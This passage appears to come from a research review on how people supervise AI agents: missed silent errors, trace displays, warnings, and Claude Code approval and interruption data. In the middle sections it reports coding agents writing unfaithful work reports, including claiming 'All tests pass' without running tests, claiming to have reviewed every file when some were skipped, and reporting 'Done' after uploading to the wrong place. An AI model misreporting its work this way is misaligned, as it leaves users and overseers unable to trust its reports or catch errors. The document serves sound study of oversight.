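Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the error. A participant who runs several irrelevant tests and feels sure of the result, but misses the error, shows perceived and behavioral oversight without effective oversight.

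Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had caught an error. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). In the first round, their average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the error and 4.30 when they fixed it. Seeing how their first three solutions had done afterward had no significant effect on their confidence, which still averaged 3.94 when they missed an error in the second round.

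Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when participants fixed the error and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, participants gave these ratings after each task, so finding an error may have made them feel more thorough. The ratings were also a poor way to compare people, since those who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time or run more tests.

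Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to catch the missed errors. Participants weren't typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the error, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, perhaps because they spent more time reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

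Beginner programmers fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which makes sense if catching an error depends mainly on understanding the work. Someone who has delegated hundreds of tasks may be good at giving instructions but still not think to test a refund.

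People can also be confident yet miss errors when they review AI output that involves no agent. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a program's result is right. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, with average confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took longer to spot a faulty assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one by mistake (97 seconds).

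Some faults were especially hard to spot. One program listed the items that two lists had in common, and its faulty assertion failed only if the first list repeated an item. Only 10% of participants spotted this fault, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same program. AI-written explanations didn't improve accuracy overall, and those that left out part of what the assertion did made participants more confident than having no explanation.

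More experienced programmers did no better than less experienced ones, unlike in the agent study. The two experiments used different tasks, and the agent study had few people at either end of the skill range, so it is unclear how much expertise helps users find errors.

People also miss errors in agents' work outside programming. *HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that presents evidence for an agent's answers. Its 14 participants also checked web agents' answers in an ordinary interface. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants ended with the wrong answer in 14 of the 56 trials with this interface, even though checking was their only task.

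None of these experiments shows that people miss more errors because an agent did the work. Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group whose members got the same faulty code from a chat assistant and pasted it in themselves. Participants also had reason to be suspicious, because two thirds of the agent's first attempts contained an error. But nothing serious depended on the code, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason.

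### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that seeing an AI cite an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. The researchers therefore tested whether a visible failure made people more likely to catch a silent error later.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the task right after a failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This could mean that a failure makes people alert and that a single success makes them relax again.

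The comparison is very fragile. Each participant had the same order of tasks in both rounds, so the 24 results come from 12 people and the 11 results from six. Only two of the six programming tasks appeared in both groups, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The difference remained after adjustment for difficulty, but that can't rule out much with so few people.

The results also don't fit very well with the idea that a visible failure made people alert and the effect then wore off. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent errors, so the success rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. The six people in the smaller group may instead have been worse at these tasks or had harder ones.

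The count is also uncertain. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants fixed 40% of all the silent errors that came after a visible failure. That would be 14 of 35, but the fixes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's result becomes 2 of 11. A simple significance test that treats every task as independent would then give a p-value of about 0.14 instead of the published 0.023. The researchers describe the finding as suggestive.

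Participants improved between rounds, fixing 28% of silent errors in the first and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but more of those checks led them to recognize the error. One participant who had felt sure of all three solutions began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after learning that one had failed. Feedback on specific work may therefore improve people's checking even if it doesn't lower their confidence. But everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

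### What an agent's own report leaves out

Participants in the programming study could see the finished code, which gave them much more information to find errors with than a user has who reads only the agent's final report.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with logs of what the agents had done, using a collection of 5,851 real work sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

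Leaving out actions isn't necessarily a fault, since a good summary omits most details, but a user can't judge from the report alone whether the missing actions matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave the reports to a language model and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, such as reading or changing files. Its average F1 score was only 0.20. Reports were almost as complete when the developer later had to change or remove the agent's code as when they didn't, so an incomplete report is only a weak sign of a problem with the code.

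Agents skipped about 28% of the steps in their stated plans. An agent's report tended to match what it had done when it followed its plan, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. For example, the consultant's agent might plan to check her price list and then write to Dana, but take the price from an old quotation without opening the list. If its report follows the plan, the consultant will read that it checked the list.

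This result describes the general pattern of reports, because the researchers compared broad types of action, not the truth of each sentence. They also found specific false statements, such as one agent's report that "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but not run any tests.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions against the agents' records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). One researcher made the judgments and another verified them, so the two assessments were not fully independent.

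An agent can do a lot of real work and still report falsely that it has finished. In one case, an agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place. The user found out only by looking at the intended destination, which still showed the old conflicts. Reading the report more carefully or checking the test results would not have revealed the error.

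Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the problem. Dealing with the problem typically took three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the user's reading and thinking. These figures cover only errors that users caught, so they don't measure the consequences of errors that nobody noticed.

Agents also overstate how much they have checked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 AI models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 53% claimed full coverage and another 27% didn't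 disclose that files had been skipped.

Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. A user who is reassured by "I reviewed all the files" may therefore be relying on one of the worse reviews.

Agents seem to report more accurately on small jobs. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), agents made simple changes to small programs. Most never claimed that tests had passed without running any, and never failed to mention a destructive command. The worst performer had a reporting problem of this general kind in five of 18 runs. Agents have more to leave out when they report on longer jobs, and users have the most reason to rely on a summary of those jobs.

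Users have more reason to trust an agent that admits failure than one that claims success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built or improved other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but the difference can help a user with little time decide what to check. The consultant can probably believe her agent if it reports that it couldn't find the current price, but she still needs to look at the sent email if it reports that everything is done.

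### Which warnings help

Warnings might prompt users to look more closely. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people who each completed three tasks with misleading agents. Some participants saw one notice at the start, some saw a reminder beside every response, and others got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious.

Participants noticed something unusual in 8.6% of tasks with the single notice, 20% with the constant reminder and 25% with the interrupting alert. Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but their tables imply a share of tasks. Across all three groups, 85 people, or 28%, noticed something at least once.

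Even these figures overstate how many people noticed the problem, because they include people who answered "Unsure" when asked whether they had seen anything questionable. Participants correctly described the problem in only 2.7% of tasks with the single notice and 17.2% with the alert. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the study describes three groups of about 100 people in one place but lists groups of 183, 60 and 60 in its results tables.

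Alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. When an agent wrote a cover letter, participants noticed a problem in 6% of cases with the single notice and 40% with the alert. For web searches, the rate rose from 10% to 50%. But it rose only from 8% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9% to 15% for email. An alert can make the consultant check a message to Dana, but the consultant still has to work out what is wrong with it.

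The researchers also knew where the problems were, because they had arranged for the agents to mislead people. A warning system in an ordinary product would have to detect suspicious output itself. It would miss some problems and interrupt people over harmless work, and users who got many false alarms might start to dismiss the alerts as readily as they approve permission prompts.

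## Tests of displays meant to help users find errors

Users who suspect an error can look for it in the agent's trace, and several research groups have redesigned traces to make errors easier to find. In tests so far, people using the new displays have mostly checked faster and felt surer of their conclusions, but it is much less clear that they caught more errors.

### What people miss in an ordinary trace

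*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents. Magentic-UI shows users a trace of its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Users can also watch the browser live and take over.

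In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. User and agent together produced a wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

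The failed pizza order shows how a trace can mislead even someone who reads it. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two. Reading the trace more carefully would not have helped because the trace was wrong, so the participant needed to look at the cart.

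In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price for six participants and estimated it instead. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other by happening to watch at the right moment. The failure rates therefore reflect the agent's limits as well as its users' inattention, since a user could spot a problem and still be unable to fix it.

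Some participants had doubts but didn't pursue them. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. The second case is hard to call overreliance, because the participant knew about the error and didn't mind it.

### Flowchart, citations or a checklist

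Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer briefly in text, and clicking an underlined phrase opened the screenshot that supported it. The specification display had a checklist of everything that must be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, for example, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

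Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They saw two wrong answers and one right one with each display, and could always open the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
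| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification display may look best only because its errors were easier to find, since each display was tested on different tasks. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgments. People who used the specification took longer and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The extra reading may have helped them as much as the checklist did.

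The flowchart's weakness is easier to explain, because participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." A flowchart of the consultant's task might show the agent reading Dana's email, looking up the price, writing a reply and moving the call. Those are the right steps, and they would look sensible even if the price came from an old quotation. A specification could list "price taken from the March quotation" as an assumption, which the consultant could then question.

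An experiment on AI-assisted writing weakly supports drawing attention to assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who got a prompt about the assumptions in an AI's plan overrelied less than people who got a "what if" prompt, but not reliably less than people who got no prompt.

### A better display that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, with about five minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong.

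Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. The averages they publish also make it possible to work out how many answers of each kind people judged correctly:

| Result | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
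| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display did not help participants catch any more errors. Accuracy rose only because they accepted two correct answers that people using the ordinary trace had rejected.

Participants caught errors about 15% faster with the new display. But they caught only 13 errors in each condition, so the true effect could be anything from a large speedup to a slight slowdown.

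The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so their doubts were a useful sign that they should look again. With the new display, they were about equally confident either way. This result also comes from only 11 missed errors with each display, and the rise in confidence about those errors is barely statistically significant.

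The researchers suspect that the green check marks misled users. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the user saw a green check. In the pizza order, a requirement such as "all three items are in the cart" would have had a green check.

The test may have hidden some benefits of the display. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would have helped them find errors whichever display they had. The test may also have made the display look better than it would in practice, because the researchers wrote the checklists by hand and software would probably make mistakes in writing them.

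### Opening the pages behind an answer

*HANSEL* describes a display that reopens the webpages an agent relied on for its answer, with the agent's searches and filters in place and the evidence highlighted in red. A language model chooses which pages to show. The pages are live, so the user can correct a setting and see what changes. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. A user who notices the highlighted location can type in "Detroit" and keep the agent's other filters.

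This approach avoids much of the reading. The researchers analyzed 96 web tasks and found that agents took about 12 steps on average, but people needed only a quarter of those steps to check the answer. A live page can also reveal errors that a written trace hides. If the participant who ordered the pizza had seen the cart itself, it would have been obvious that an item was missing.

The 14 participants checked eight answers each, alternating between HANSEL and an ordinary interface with links to the agent's sources. They had to submit the correct answer themselves, which is harder than saying that the agent's answer is wrong. Successful checks took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the ordinary interface. Participants completed half of their successful HANSEL checks without leaving it, but with the ordinary interface they nearly always opened a separate browser.

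When the agent was wrong, participants found the correct answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the ordinary interface. Accuracy across all the tasks was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But average confidence was higher with HANSEL, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82.

Some of that confidence was justified, since HANSEL's users were right at least as often. But some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without checking whether those actions were correct. The researchers don't report confidence separately for missed errors, so it is unclear whether HANSEL made people surer of wrong answers, as Microsoft's display did.

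HANSEL can also leave out evidence. Its language model found 86% of the pages that human reviewers considered necessary, and a user may not realize that one is missing. Sometimes the lack of evidence is a useful warning, as when an agent answers from memory and there is no page to show. But if a similar display opened the old quotation behind the agent's email to Dana and highlighted the price, the price would match the email, and the consultant would still have to notice the quotation's date.

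Other redesigned traces also make information easier to find. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight people questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. Participants took 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 with an existing one, and they answered 93% of questions correctly instead of 80%. However, they knew what to look for and had guidance on where to find it, and they were not asked whether the agent's work was right. The display also draws agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office, a mild form of humanlike framing whose effect the study can't separate from that of the better layout.

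Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) report in *From Watching to Steering* that a diagram of a coding agent's steps helped people understand and diagnose errors better than ordinary logs did. Users can also go back to the step where the agent went wrong, correct it and continue from there. That could make them more willing to act on an error they have found, because they don't have to discard the agent's good work. But people diagnosing a failure already know that something went wrong, unlike users whose agent has made a silent error.

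### Showing what else the agent could have done

An agent's answer can be wrong for a particular user even if every step was reasonable. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the students are state residents, and the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door. Her request didn't mention residency, and checking the agent's price against the website wouldn't have revealed the problem. A path map would show her the prices under other assumptions.

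The researchers tested the idea on data analysis, where several defensible methods can give very different results. They asked 48 novice analysts to each consider two questions, one about whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and one about fights between capuchin monkeys. Participants gave an initial estimate, looked at results they believed an AI had produced, and then gave a final estimate. For one question, they saw a single analysis, which was always the lowest or highest of nine. For the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine, along with the choices behind each.

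To measure deference, the researchers used the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves toward a piece of advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates 10, sees an AI result of 30 and changes her estimate to 25. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the AI's result, so her weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its result.

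Participants put less weight on an extreme result when they also saw alternatives. The average weight fell by 0.28, which in the example would mean moving to about 19 instead of 25. Few would have thought of the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis. Knowing what to test was also the main difficulty in the programming experiment on silent errors.

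When participants saw alternatives, they spent 138 seconds longer on the results, rated the task 0.67 points more complex on a nine-point scale, and found the display somewhat harder to use. Showing three analyses may be enough, since showing all nine reduced the weight participants gave extreme results only slightly more, and that difference could be due to chance.

However, a lower weight on extreme results doesn't necessarily mean that people thought more independently. Suppose the participant who started at 10 sees results of 5, 15 and 30, and changes her estimate to 15. Her weight on the highest result is only 5/20, or 0.25, but she has fully adopted the middle result. Five participants said they had relied on the middle analysis. People who saw alternatives gave ranges of plausible values that were at most slightly wider, so the disagreement between the analyses doesn't seem to have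 made them much less certain.

The experiment also had no errors for participants to find, because all nine analyses were defensible. It shows that people defer less to one extreme result, but not that they become better at telling good results from bad ones. Experts chose the alternative analyses, and an agent might leave out an important one.

A path map could help with silent errors like the consultant's if it included the right path. It might show that Dana's price is $900 in the March quotation and $1,100 in the current list. The consultant would then see that the price depends on the source, even if she had never thought to ask which one the agent used.

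### Showing choices while the agent works

In most of these tests, people reviewed work that the agent had already finished. In everyday use, the agent may have already sent an email, for example, before the user reviews its work. Some displays also let users step in while the agent is working, but watching an agent is tedious.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. Ten said they often watch an agent work so they can catch mistakes. One had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder." But watching often felt like a waste of time, and participants mostly found the agents' traces impossible to follow. A participant without a technical background said of the agent, "I basically trust it." Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven looked at their phones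 or social media. For several, these distractions lasted longer than they had intended.

The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own. While the agent works, Sidecar lists choices the agent has made that the user didn't ask for, such as how many dishes to plan for each guest at a potluck. It also suggests ideas to explore, and users can ask it questions. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so users can think aloud there without affecting it.

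Sixteen people tried Sidecar, half while making short videos with an agent and half while building small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and another without it. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. With Sidecar, they also felt more involved in the agent's work and thought they made more progress while they waited.

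Six participants said they discovered unwanted decisions before the agent had finished. With Sidecar, one realized early that the agent was building the wrong kind of game and stepped in. Without it, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface. An early warning like this would be especially valuable for an agent that sends emails, if it appeared before the emails went out.

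But these accounts don't show that Sidecar helps people catch more errors. The researchers planted no mistakes and did not count how many unwanted choices people caught with and without it. In a questionnaire, participants' typical rating for noticing choices they hadn't asked for rose from 5 to 6 out of 7, and their rating of how well they felt they understood the agent also improved, but neither difference was statistically significant.

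Sidecar also made waiting more mentally demanding, with the typical rating doubling from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Some of the effort went into suggestions that participants didn't need. Sidecar showed one designer decisions about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing. Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so they might be less likely to notice a bad choice that Sidecar didn't list.

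### Catching more errors or just checking faster

None of these displays has been clearly better than an ordinary trace at helping people catch errors. The specification display came closest in the comparison of three prototypes, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers tested an improved version against the ordinary trace on balanced tasks. That version and HANSEL mainly made people faster and more confident. Agentic Path Maps reduced deference but slowed checking, and Sidecar kept people's attention on the task.

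The studies are too small to show that the displays don't work. HANSEL's users corrected 68% of the agent's wrong answers, compared with 61% for users of the ordinary interface. A study would need roughly 700 wrong answers for each interface to have a good chance of confirming a difference that size, and this one had 28.

Faster checking could also matter more at home than in a laboratory, where checking was the participants' job. People skip checks that take too long, so someone who would never read a long trace might spend two minutes on a few highlighted pages. More people would then find errors, even if each check was no more reliable. But a display that makes users overconfident could have the opposite effect, because they might stop looking sooner or approve work they would otherwise question. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to let people decide whether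 to check and count the errors they miss.

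## Records of how people supervise agents in daily use

In daily use, people decide for themselves whether to check an agent's work, and the companies that run agents can log these decisions. Most published figures come from Anthropic and its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, where the agent never asks for permission. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

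More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops, typically about 45 seconds.

Anthropic favors the reading that users move from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Another reading is that they become complacent as the agent keeps working well and stop reviewing its actions. The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading, since someone who has stopped paying attention is unlikely to interrupt. But the increase is only four turns in a hundred, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

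Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic's model Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users either had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

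### Telling complacency from watching

Users who switch to auto-approve could interrupt more often even if they watch no more closely. Suppose the consultant objects to something in nine turns out of a hundred. With permission prompts on, she refuses a prompt in four of those turns and interrupts in the other five. With auto-approve, she has no prompts to refuse, so she interrupts in all nine. Her interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, but she objects no more often than before.

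Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. They may also differ from beginners because people who disliked the agent probably left long before their 750th session. Following the same people over time would help separate the effect of experience from the effect of some users leaving.

Researchers would also need to know how often users interrupt auto-approved sessions. Anthropic reports auto-approval and interruptions separately, so many of the extra interruptions could come from people who still approve each step.

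The most useful data would show which turns contained errors. If users are becoming complacent, the share of the agent's errors they catch should fall as they gain experience. That share should hold steady or rise if they are learning to supervise, and they should catch more errors early enough to prevent damage.

A fall in interventions is hard to interpret by itself. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have become less careful, or they may have intervened less because the agent had improved and needed less correction.

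### An independent record of coding sessions

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Claude Code users in this group interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns. That rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

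Users also objected after the agent had finished. About 46% of their messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. A language model classified the messages, and it agreed with human judges on only 79% of a test sample, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Users object only to problems they notice. An automatic scanner found 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves. Users objected about equally often in both kinds of session. Such weaknesses often give no visible sign, so even users who frequently correct the agent can miss them. However, the projects and programmers also differed between the two kinds of session, and a single type of weakness accounted for a third of the scanner's findings.

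The two records differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. If their figure is more typical, users can't count on the agent to tell them when it needs supervision.

Their sample also usually leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, so some of the worst failures are missing. About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

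### Why users reject plans but approve commands

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic put the approval rate for prompts at 93% and blamed "approval fatigue".

Users may have stronger opinions about plans than about how the agent carries them out. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), researchers used a model to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The consultant, for example, knows whether she wants to offer Dana a discount but may have no opinion on which function the agent should use to search her mail.

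Plans are also easier to reject. They are usually in ordinary language, and the agent hasn't started work, so asking for a different approach wastes little effort. Because plans are rare, users are less likely to approve them out of habit. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the handover from planning to work made up 0.1% of the agent's actions, but 14.7% of interrupted turns ended there.

A plan also gives users more to object to. Suppose a plan contains 16 separate choices and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a single command. The chance that she objects to at least one is

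1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

This matches the actual rejection rate for plans. Real plans vary in length and their choices aren't independent, but the calculation shows that users could reject a far larger share of plans than of commands without examining each choice any more carefully.

People may reject many plans without singling out the flawed ones. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones. Some Claude Code users may reject a sound plan because they have thought of something to add.

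### What the approval rate leaves out

The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users could have such broad rules.

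62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of sessions started with the checks off. These choices may matter more than any single answer to a permission prompt, because one click can remove hundreds of later decisions.

Even for prompts that users do see, the approval rate barely separates careful reviewers from careless ones, as the earlier example of 1,000 actions showed. It can even make a careless reviewer look stricter than a perfect one, because users also refuse harmless commands when they change their minds or prefer another method. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and one reviewer catches only 13.6% of those, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment:

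| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused, out of 5 | Harmless commands refused, out of 995 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangerous commands | 0.7 on average | 0 | 99.9% |
| Catches all danger but is fussy | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Catches no danger and is fussy | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The two fussy reviewers have the same approval rate as Claude Code's users, but one catches every dangerous command and the other catches none. If dangerous commands are this rare, at least 25 of every 30 refusals must be of harmless commands, so the approval rate mostly reflects how often people want something done differently. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent improved, or that Anthropic counted differently.

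To measure overreliance, a company could have experts identify the dangerous commands in a random sample of prompts without knowing how users had answered. It could then report separately how often users approved dangerous and harmless commands. The sample would have to be large, since 10,000 prompts would contain only about 50 dangerous commands at the rate in the example.

### Harm in flagged sessions

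Anthropic has published one comparison that measures harm directly. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model rated how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For example, deleting rows from a database that a business depends on scored 7 out of 10 for severity.

Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in which an automated check reviewed the agent's actions. Unlike the experiment with paid testers, these sessions involved real work with real consequences, but both results favor the automated check.

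However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions of each kind. If the safety system flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 with the automated check, about six manual sessions and seven automated ones would contain serious harm, so the automated check would do slightly worse overall. The actual flagging rates could equally make its advantage larger.

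Users also chose how to supervise the agent. Someone who works on important systems may prefer manual approval because a mistake would do more damage, and those sessions would contain more serious harm even if the user reviewed every command well. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the company doesn't say how many there were.

Users in the manual-approval sessions may not have reviewed much either. A user's broad rules can let a dangerous command run without a prompt, whereas Anthropic's automated check ignores the broadest rules. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from actions that users were never asked to approve. The result is better evidence about manual approval as people set it up than about how well people judge the actions they review. Anthropic said in its earlier article that replacing careful manual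 review of every action with the automated check was "arguably a regression".

Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, says users are interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats that use its automated review. As products ask users for approval less often, researchers will learn less from approval records about how people supervise agents.

### Four ways to supervise a web agent

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each did 20 tasks with an agent in their web browser. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a flight from Phoenix to Miami, and chose the other ten themselves. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and users could let it continue, pause it or take over.

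The researchers grouped participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did themselves, when they did it, and whether they handed control back:

| Style | How often the user stepped in | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | No typical point | The agent finished the task |
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | The user usually kept control |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | User and agent took turns |
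| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The user handed control back |

Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to free an agent that was stuck in a loop, or to prevent an action they couldn't undo. They also stepped in when they discovered a preference they hadn't mentioned. Someone who asks for toothpaste, for example, may realize they want a particular brand only when the agent picks a different one. In a log, such interruptions would look like corrections even though the agent had followed its instructions.

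The four styles are a convenient description, not established personality types. The researchers set their software to find four groups, and the 20 participants average five per group. All participants were aged 20 to 30. They could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the records probably understate how often things went wrong.

The styles also don't show who supervised well. A hands-off user may have been complacent, or may have judged correctly that the agent needed no help. The researchers did not count the errors that people missed.

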